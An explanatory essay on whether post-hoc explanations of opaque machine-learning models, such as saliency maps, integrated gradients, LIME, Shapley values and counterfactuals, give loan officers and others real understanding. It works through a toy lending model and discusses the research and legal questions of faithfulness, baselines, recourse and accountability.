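# Do post-hoc explanations show that people understand opaque AI models?

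## Opaque models, explanations and the person who must answer for a decision

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use machine-learning models, programs that derive their own rules from past data, to inform decisions about people. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn an input into an output, even with full access to the numbers inside. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model's output, produced by a separate step after the model has been built. It may be a list of the factors that counted most, a heat map over an image, a small change to the input that would have altered the result, some similar past cases, or a paragraph of text. Much of the research in explainable AI is on methods for producing these explanations.

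Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant on a model's advice. The applicant wants to know why, and a manager or regulator may ask later. The officer did not build the model and cannot look inside it. She has only the score and the explanation beside it on the screen. She can read the explanation out, but it is not obvious that this gives the reason for the refusal, or that she knew what she was relying on when she refused the loan.

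European law already gives weight to such accounts. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing too low. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the customer has a right to a description clear enough to show which personal data were used in the assessment and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that duty, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may. The ruling protects the person refused, not the officer, but it rests on a distinction that matters to both, between having the whole model and understanding it.

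### What makes a model opaque

In *How the machine thinks*, whose cases include credit scoring and loan qualification, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep its model secret, the reader may lack technical training, or the model may be opaque because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. A court order can end secrecy and a course of study can provide the training, but neither does much about the third source.

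A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, which training adjusts little by little to reduce the network's errors. Anyone with the file can print the weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) grants that this makes the network transparent, but only in a trivial sense, since nobody can look through the numbers and see what they do together. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), drawing on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, says that people lack both the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs and an account of how the weights carry out those rules.

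The loan officer could manage without the account of the weights. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys the idea that opacity is relative to a person. A system is opaque to anyone who does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Zednik then asks which elements matter to the different people involved with a system that assesses loan risk. A teller who types in the applicant's details needs to know what to enter in each field and which output to pass on. A software engineer needs to know which internal variables she can change. The back-office employee who makes the decision, the applicant and the outside examiner each have other questions. So an explanation that satisfies the engineer may not help the loan officer, and a test on engineers cannot show whether it does.

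Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish the opacity of a model's predictions from the opacity of its learning. Developers know the full training procedure but often cannot explain how it changes the weights over time. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update affects the next, and the course of training depends on the particular training data. They argue that because networks learn by means of these properties, removing them would change how the systems learn, and some of the opacity may be irreducible. This argument concerns training and does not show that nobody can explain why a finished model refused a particular applicant.

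### A lending model small enough to check

Explanations of a real opaque model are hard to judge because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. The toy model below avoids this problem. It takes two yes/no features, steady income and prosperous postcode, and gives an approval score. It approves at 0.5 or above. All figures are fictional.

| Steady income | Prosperous postcode | Approval score | Decision |
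|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Approve |

Compared with an applicant who has neither feature, income alone adds 0.2 to the score and postcode alone adds 0.1. If the two effects added up, an applicant with both would score 0.4 and be refused a loan. The actual score is 0.9. The remaining 0.5 comes from the combination and belongs to neither feature alone, which is a problem for any explanation that divides the score among individual features.

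Anyone can understand a four-row table without help. Suppose instead that the table is hidden inside a network with millions of weights, and the officer sees only a score and an explanation. Unlike the reader, she can't compare the explanation with the table.

### Reading a model and explaining one

The lending model is directly readable when it is set out as a table. Under the strict test in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a model is readable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton calls this simulatability, but the term now more often means whether a person can predict the model's output, which researchers measure by testing people. The usual example of a readable model is a linear regression, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. *The Conflict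 Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) also gives this example.

The type of model doesn't guarantee that people can understand it, though. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to read than a compact neural network. Even a short list of weights can mislead, because the weight on vaccination can link it to more flu or less depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

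A post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged and, in Lipton's phrase, answers the question "what else can the model tell me?" The advantage is that the bank can keep its most accurate model and explain it afterwards. Lipton also notes that people are interpretable only in this sense. A doctor may reach a diagnosis by one process and explain it by quite another, and patients still find the explanation useful.

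Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to this where liberty or health is at stake. She criticised explanations that consist of a second, simpler model built to copy the opaque one. She argued that such a copy must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. In the lending example, the rule "approve everyone with a prosperous postcode" agrees with the model in three rows out of four, but misdescribes it for applicants who have the postcode without the income. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper highly critical of much of the field, similarly argue that either the second model is unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is.

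The argument is weaker against an explanation that isn't meant to copy the model. The statement "With a prosperous postcode, this applicant would have scored 0.9" is exactly true, but its flaw is that it leaves out so much of what the model does.

Rudin's alternative was to use a readable model from the start. She reported a 2018 result that three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used and that required more than 130 factors. Her general claim that readable models need not be less accurate was strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as a bank holds. It is much less clear what the equivalent rules would be for a model that reads X-rays. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Researchers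 had made that claim about attention, a component of language models that weights some words above others, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. Here the global explanation is that the model approves only applicants who have both a steady income and a better postcode. The applicant who scored 0.3 had a steady income but a poorer postcode, so the true local explanation is that he was refused because of his postcode. Someone with a better postcode but no steady income would be refused because of their income. Someone with neither would still be refused if only one of the two changed.

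All three local explanations are correct, but none of them gives the global rule. An officer who sees a single case cannot tell which of several global rules produced it. She could soon work out the rule from a handful of refusals if the model used two features, but not if it used hundreds, and the local explanation may change quickly from case to case. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may greatly change a saliency map, the heat map that marks which pixels affected an image model's output.

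### Faithful, plausible, understood

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the person reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that researchers conflated the two, often without saying which one they were testing. Understanding belongs to the person, not to the explanation. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, but a rough standard is enough for the loan case. The officer understands the model if she can say what it would do with other applicants, and why.

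Suppose the screen shows "irregular repayment history" for the applicant who scored 0.3. The officer believes this because it is the kind of reason banks have. But the model receives no repayment history, so the explanation is plausible and false. If the applicant pays every bill on time for a year and reapplies, he will score 0.3 again.

Now suppose the screen shows a faithful explanation, "postcode not prosperous". The officer looks at the applicant's salary, finds the reason absurd, blames a software fault and learns nothing from the explanation.

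A colleague has entered all four combinations into the test system and written down the scores. When the explanation "irregular repayment history" appears on her screen, she knows it is false. It is neither faithful to the model nor plausible to her, but she still understands the model. This matters for experiments too, because people who have an explanation and understand the model may have learned how it works from something else.

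Misunderstanding is hardest to notice when the explanation is faithful and the officer believes it. She reads "postcode not prosperous", which is true, and wrongly concludes that a good postcode is enough. The next applicant has the postcode but no steady income. She expects an approval, but the score is 0.2.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes it to be the model's real reasoning. Rudin shows how easily an explanation could match a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Records of age and criminal history correlate with race, so a second model could accurately reproduce a risk tool's predictions by using race. The "explanation" would then be that the defendant is black, although the tool never used race.

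Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model by inspecting it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers have to use indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats the validity of those tests as an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

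An explanation can also improve people's decisions without showing them how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

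### From the screen to the person responsible

People demand that an explanation prove understanding largely because they worry about responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a tracing condition, which requires that a system's behaviour lead back to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) stresses that putting a human in the process is not enough if the human cannot effectively supervise what the system does.

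*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a hiring system in which an algorithm scores video interviews and neither the employer nor the candidate learns how it produces the scores. Probably no one at that employer could have the technical half of the understanding. The loan officer seems better placed, because she at least has an explanation. Lima and colleagues report a common expectation that explanations will let people trace responsibility back to designers and users, but doubt that post-hoc explanations can do this.

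For the line on her screen to make the officer someone who can answer for the refusal, five things have to hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next:

1. The explanation method computes something definite, such as the score this applicant would have had with a different postcode.
2. What it computes matches what the model relied on.
3. The officer grasps it, well enough to know that a prosperous postcode will not help someone without a steady income.
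4. She decides better because of it, catching more of the model's wrong refusals without overturning the right ones.
5. When a decision does harm, others can place responsibility on a person who understood what she was relying on.

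## How saliency maps and feature attributions are computed

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. A saliency map does the same for the pixels of an image. "Contributed" is too vague to compute, so each method defines it with a specific calculation. The plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values all define it differently. Their results can look alike when shown as coloured bars or a heat map, but they measure different things about the model.

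The lending model is small enough to run all four by hand. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, one formula reproduces every row of its table:

score = 0.1 + 0.2 × income + 0.1 × postcode + 0.5 × income × postcode

The final term is the effect of the combination.

### The plain gradient

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to build saliency maps for image classifiers.

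Their method starts from a trained network, an image I₀ and a class such as "dog", for which the network computes a score S. The score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but close to I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The weights w are the slopes. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to work out how to adjust a network, computes all of them in one pass. A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest, which leaves one non-negative number per pixel. Where the resulting map is bright, a small change to the pixel would move the score a lot, up or down.

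They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from image labels, without marked object positions. So the maps did carry information about where the object was. But because the maps have no signs, they can't show whether the bright pixels raised the score.

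In the lending model, the slopes for the applicant with both features are 0.7 for income and 0.6 for postcode. They add up to 1.3, more than the score of 0.9, so they cannot be shares of it.

A slope can also be zero for a feature that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a tiny example, a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

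Suppose a model has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map would show x as unimportant, even though the output would have been 0 at x = 0. Researchers call this saturation. Similarly, if a lending score stopped rising above a certain salary, the gradient for salary would be 0 for the best-paid applicants. That correctly indicates that a slightly different salary wouldn't change their scores, but it doesn't explain why the scores are high.

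### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed was to measure the slope all the way from a reference input to the actual one. The reference, or baseline, stands for the absence of the features. For photographs they used a black image. For feature i, input x and baseline x′, the attribution is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The integral is the average slope of the network's output with respect to feature i along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The method multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value from the baseline to the input. It requires the network's gradients, an input and a baseline. For each feature, it returns a signed number that measures the feature's contribution, along that line, to the difference between the network's outputs for the baseline and the input.

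In the saturated example, take the baseline 0 and the input 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral by adding slopes at separate points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and advised developers to check the sum of the attributions against F(x) − F(x′).

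For the lending model, the calculation starts with an applicant who has neither feature and increases both together. The slope for income rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and averages 0.45, while the slope for postcode rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and averages 0.35. The two averages add up to 0.8, which is the difference between the model's output with both features (0.9) and with neither (0.1).

The choice of a straight line affects how credit is divided. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the first input, which is smaller all along the line, while Shapley values would split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result seemed "somewhat subjective", but argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. *Four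 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four new proofs based on different lists of requirements. Such proofs show which method follows from a list of requirements, but not whether a loan officer needs a method that meets them.

### LIME

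Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that needs only the model's outputs and no access to its inside. LIME fits a simple model g to the outputs of the opaque model f near one input. It looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z ranges over altered versions of the input, π(z) gives more weight to versions closer to the original, and Ω(g) keeps g simple, for instance by allowing it at most ten features.

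LIME first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many altered versions by deleting words or greying out patches at random, runs the model on each, and fits the weighted sum that best approximates the model near the original input. The explanation is a short list of parts with their signed weights. With 5,000 altered versions, explaining one output of a thousand decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one image classification took about ten minutes.

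LIME's weights depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose LIME runs the lending model once on each of its four rows, for the applicant with both features. If all rows count equally, the weights are 0.45 for income and 0.35 for postcode. If a row counts only a quarter as much for each feature that differs from the applicant's, the weights become 0.6 and 0.5, even though the model is the same. Neither fit correctly captures how the two features combine. The second predicts a score of 0.38 for income alone, where the model gives 0.3, and an impossible −0.22 for an applicant with neither feature.

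Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can express. For example, a list of image patches can't explain why a model labels every sepia photograph "retro".

These problems may not matter much for coarser purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one explanation, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. An analyst could see from this that something was wrong, and could probably have seen it with a somewhat wider or narrower neighbourhood too.

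### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which the profit rises when she joins, over all the groups she could join. To explain a model, analysts put features in place of employees and the score in place of the profit:

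φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, where n is the total number of features and |S| is the number in S. The value v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when feature i is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

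The lending model has two orders. The baseline is an applicant with neither feature, who scores 0.1.

- If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, adding 0.2. The postcode then raises it to 0.9, adding 0.6.
- If the postcode comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.2, adding 0.1. Income then raises it to 0.9, adding 0.7.

Income averages 0.45 and postcode 0.35, which sum to 0.8. Integrated gradients and LIME with equal weights give the same values here, but only because the model is so simple. The calculation gives each feature half of the 0.5 that belongs to the combination, so a reader can't tell from the two numbers that there was a combination.

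Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this approach into wide use under the name SHAP. An exact calculation needs the score for every set of features, which means more than a million sets for 20 features. Their Kernel SHAP method estimates the result from a weighted regression like LIME's. It replaces LIME's weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen by judgment, with ones that make the regression return Shapley values:

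π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of feature sets of size |S|. The weights are largest for sets with very few features or nearly all of them.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one additive attribution has three properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the proof takes v(S) as given, and a lending model does not come with a score for an applicant whose postcode is "absent", so someone has to decide what to put in its place. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that people had decided this in several ways, with very different results, and concluded that the uniqueness result had lost its meaning.

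### The baseline is the analyst's choice

The simplest way to make a feature absent is to replace it with the baseline's value. With a baseline applicant who has a steady income but no prosperous postcode, the comparison starts at 0.3. Income is the same in both applicants, so swapping it changes nothing and its Shapley value is 0. The postcode gets the whole 0.6. Other baselines give other answers:

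| Applicant | Baseline | Difference in score | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | Neither | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Both features | Income only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both features | Postcode only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Income only | Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Income only | Both features | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The last two rows are for the applicant the bank refused, who scored 0.3. When the baseline has neither feature, the officer's screen shows that his income raised his score and his postcode had no effect. When the baseline is an approved applicant, it shows that his postcode accounts for the entire shortfall. Both sets of numbers are correct, but only the second helps the officer explain the refusal.

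This method always gives an attribution of zero to a feature whose value matches the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi saw a use for this in explaining a loan refusal to someone who might want to hear only about things she can change, such as getting a diploma. Setting the baseline age to her own would exclude age from the explanation. It would also keep her from learning that age had counted heavily against her, if it had.

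An all-zeros baseline is no safer as a neutral starting point, because the attributions can depend on how a feature is coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a model that makes the same prediction for a man whether male is coded as 0 or 1. With an all-zeros baseline, his sex gets an attribution of 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second.

Analysts often average over many records instead of using a single baseline, but they then have to choose which records to include. An analyst who compares an applicant with all applicants is answering a different question from one who compares the applicant only with those who were approved.

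### Applicants who hardly exist

Suppose that about half the applicants in the bank's records have both a steady income and a prosperous postcode, about half have neither, and only a handful have one without the other. The Shapley calculation for an applicant with both still uses the scores 0.3 and 0.2, from the two rows with only one of these features. To get those scores, it combines one person's income with another person's postcode and runs the model on the resulting made-up applicant.

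The model will always return a score, but the records barely constrain what that score is, because a handful of odd cases adds almost nothing to the total error that training reduces. Another network could agree with this one about nearly every real applicant and still give those two rows quite different scores. Testing the model on more records from the same population would reveal little, since the same cases are missing there. The attribution still describes this network exactly, but half of the scores behind it come from inputs for which nobody has good evidence that the network behaves sensibly.

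Other methods also rely on unrealistic inputs. LIME greys out patches of a photograph, and integrated gradients can include applicants whose value for "steady income" is halfway between yes and no. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that Shapley values might be more prone than integrated gradients to artefacts on images, because they mix patches of the photograph with patches of the baseline. With a black baseline, integrated gradients uses only darker versions of the same photograph. The plain gradient avoids unrealistic inputs because it is computed only at the actual input, but for the same reason it misses saturated features.

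### Filling in the missing features

When analysts average over records, they can fill in a missing feature in two main ways. Independent filling draws the missing postcode from all applicants, whatever the known income. Conditional filling draws it only from applicants with the same income. If half the applicants have both features and half have neither, the average score is 0.5. The attributions for an applicant with both features must then explain why that applicant's score is 0.4 above the average.

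With independent filling, the average prediction is 0.6 when only the income is known (the mean of 0.9 and 0.3) and 0.55 when only the postcode is known. The Shapley values are then 0.225 for income and 0.175 for postcode. These values still reflect the model's greater sensitivity to income, but calculating them uses both combinations that never occur.

With conditional filling, knowing that the applicant has a steady income also means knowing that he has a prosperous postcode. The expected score rises to 0.9 as soon as either feature is present, so each gets 0.2. The calculation uses only combinations of features that real applicants have, but it no longer shows which feature the model uses. The postcode would still get 0.2 even if the model ignored postcodes and gave 0.9 to everyone with a steady income and 0.1 to everyone else.

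The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict deaths within five years from a survey of 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model's inputs, but conditional Shapley values still gave it weight because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. This can help a bank check whether its model is using other features as proxies for a protected characteristic, but the weight doesn't mean that the model received the characteristic as an input.

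Conditional filling is also much harder than independent filling, which only requires random draws from the records. If only one person in the records is 5.879 feet tall, there is nobody else to average over. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe workarounds, such as averaging over people of similar height or training a second model to fill the gaps, but errors in these estimates are hard to measure because the true averages are unknown.

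Researchers have disagreed about whether to fill in removed features independently of the others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports Aas and colleagues' argument that independent filling can give incorrect explanations when features are strongly correlated. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended independent filling, arguing that removing a feature is an intervention on the model's input and should leave the other features unchanged. On this view, the shortcut that Lundberg and Lee took for convenience should have been their official definition.

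Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the purpose, and tested this on loans from the LendingClub site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in the linear model they used, the independent Shapley value measures exactly how much setting a feature to its average changes the model's output. In a second test, they simulated a response to cancer drugs that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and conditional filling found more of the 40. For a bank explaining why its own model refused a loan, the first test is more relevant, and independent filling seems the better default as long as someone checks how realistic the invented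 applicants are.

Both kinds remain in use, as do the older methods. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, still treat LIME and SHAP as the popular choices for tables of data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cover both, along with integrated gradients, newer versions of it that use paths other than a straight line, and image methods such as Grad-CAM. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random, conditional and causal filling as the common options. To use causal filling, a bank would need a diagram of which features influence which. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard and estimates it with networks pretrained on tables. But Kernel SHAP normally fills in features independently, and TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees, comes in both forms. The officer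 therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" on the screen which calculation produced the bars.

### Reading an attribution

A careful reader may conclude from the first Shapley calculation that this applicant scores 0.8 higher than one with neither feature, and that averaging over both orders assigns 0.45 of the difference to income and 0.35 to postcode. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that anyone who reports the numbers should report the assumptions too.

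Losing the income would lower the applicant's score by 0.7, not by the 0.45 attributed to it, and losing the postcode would lower it by 0.6. The attributions also don't show that people with steady incomes repay their loans. Afroogh and colleagues say in their glossary that explanations in this field generally concern how a model works, not how the world works. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that integrated gradients also does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

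To study how lay readers use the bars, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five features, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. All those who saw signed attributions settled on adding up the bars for each side, often looking only at the largest and turning to the smaller ones in close cases. One went by the number of bars of each colour. When the bars were not on the screen, the students tried to remember earlier ones. A study of 20 students at one university cannot establish what lay readers do in general, but the strategy is a natural one.

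Shapley values can be added up to recover a model's score, but the reader has to add them to the baseline. The refused applicant's score is 0.3, which is the baseline of 0.1 with neither feature present, plus a single bar of +0.2. An officer who looks only at the bars would expect an approval, because the only bar is positive.

Remembering earlier bars can mislead her even if she knows the starting score. Suppose she sees an approved applicant with both features and learns that his steady income added 0.45 to the score. The next applicant has a steady income but no prosperous postcode. She adds 0.45 to the starting score of 0.1, gets 0.55, and expects the model to approve him, but his actual score is 0.3.

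## How counterfactual and example-based explanations work

The applicant who scored 0.3 may want to know what would have got him the loan, rather than how his score divides between income and postcode. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, in this case a prosperous postcode. Example-based explanations compare his case with others, such as those of similar past applicants. Both kinds of explanation depend on a measure of how similar two cases are, which somebody has to choose.

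### The search for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions without describing the model's inner workings. Their example was an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got a loan with £45,000. To find such a change, they keep the trained model f fixed and vary the input. Given the actual input x and a desired output y′, they look for the altered input x′ that minimises

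λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the output is from the target, and the second measures how far the altered input is from the actual one. λ sets the balance between them. The search repeats with a larger λ until the output is close enough to the target. Training a network is a similar problem, except that it adjusts the weights rather than the input, so the same software can do both.

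Take the lending applicant with neither feature, who scored 0.1. Let the target be 0.9 and the distance be the number of features changed.

| Altered applicant | Score | Decision | Distance | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature (no change) | 0.1 | Refuse | 0 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| Income only | 0.3 | Refuse | 1 | 1.36 | 4.6 |
| Postcode only | 0.2 | Refuse | 1 | 1.49 | 5.9 |
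| Both features | 0.9 | Approve | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When λ is 1, the unchanged applicant has the lowest total, which doesn't help him. The applicant with both features has the lowest total when λ is 10. This is his only counterfactual, because neither change alone reaches 0.5.

With a target of 0.5, the squared term would penalise a score of 0.9 as much as a score of 0.1. The search would then settle on changing income alone, and the applicant would still be 0.2 short of a loan. The formulation in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) avoids this by minimising d(x, x′) on the condition that the decision changes and x′ is a plausible input.

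### What counts as near

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the distance measure matters with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to be different for a student's predicted grade to be average. At first the search gave race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then allowed only 0 and 1, and tried three distance measures. These are the results for one Black student:

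| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Actual student) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so without scaling, an absurd rise of two grade points looks like a small change. The last measure is the one they recommended as a first choice:

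d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far people typically are from the median. Choosing the counterfactual by this distance tends to change few features, which makes the explanation short. A yes/no feature on which most people have the same value needs a different scale, because its median absolute deviation is zero.

Scaling doesn't remove the element of choice. Karimi and colleagues describe a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. She would have been approved with a salary of $100,000, or savings of $30,000, or a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000, or countless other combinations. In plain dollars, the change in savings is the smallest. But suppose salaries typically differ from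 the median by $50,000 and savings by $5,000. Then the scaled distance is 0.5 for the salary change and 1 for the savings change, so the explanation is that she needed a higher salary.

All these counterfactuals are true of the same model, and equally accurate models can also have different counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to challenge the decision on the second ground even if the extra year counts as the smaller change. He can use the first counterfactual to do better next time, since he can gain experience, but to contest the decision he needs to know about features the employer had no right to use.

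A forbidden feature may also affect a decision only in combination with another feature. Huang and Grote describe a woman who isn't white and would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but not as a white man. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

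Wachter and colleagues warned that a decision may depend on a person's race even when the nearest counterfactual leaves race unchanged. A nearest counterfactual that changes race does show that the decision depended on it. Their search for counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white students, although the same network had graded them all.

### Changing the input and getting the loan

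Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision by acting. A counterfactual may not provide it, because it describes a different input but not how to bring it about. Karimi and colleagues attribute the difference to cause and effect. Suppose the applicant with the $75,000 salary saves 30% of what she earns. A $10,000 raise would then add $3,000 to her savings, and the two increases together would be just enough for the loan. The counterfactual that changed only her salary required a $25,000 raise.

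Side effects can also work against people. In another of their examples, farmers move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude. The higher site is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making exactly the changes in a counterfactual is certain to work only if the changed features don't affect any others.

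Some changes are impossible. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, write such limits as constraints on the search: age can only go up, the number of dependants should stay the same, and a longer account history means an older customer. If no permitted action changes the decision, the person has what they call a fixed prediction. The applicant who scored 0.3 has one if he can't afford to move, even though the bank can truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan with a prosperous postcode. Lima and colleagues worry that explanations give people a false sense of control over such decisions.

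### Counterfactuals about race

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object to counterfactuals like the claim that Nora would have got a mortgage if she had not been Latina. To evaluate this claim, we have to imagine Nora with a different race and everything else the same. They argue that this makes sense only if race is a physical attribute, a view they consider scientifically outdated. If history and power created racial categories, as many philosophers think, it is unclear what "everything else" would include. They also argue that there is no neutral way to rank imagined worlds by their similarity to the real one, and that whether a counterfactual is true can depend on the ranking.

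A common defence is that researchers can change how people perceive someone's race. In a well-known experiment, employers received CVs with randomly assigned names, and white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that we can't say what people are perceiving until we say what race is.

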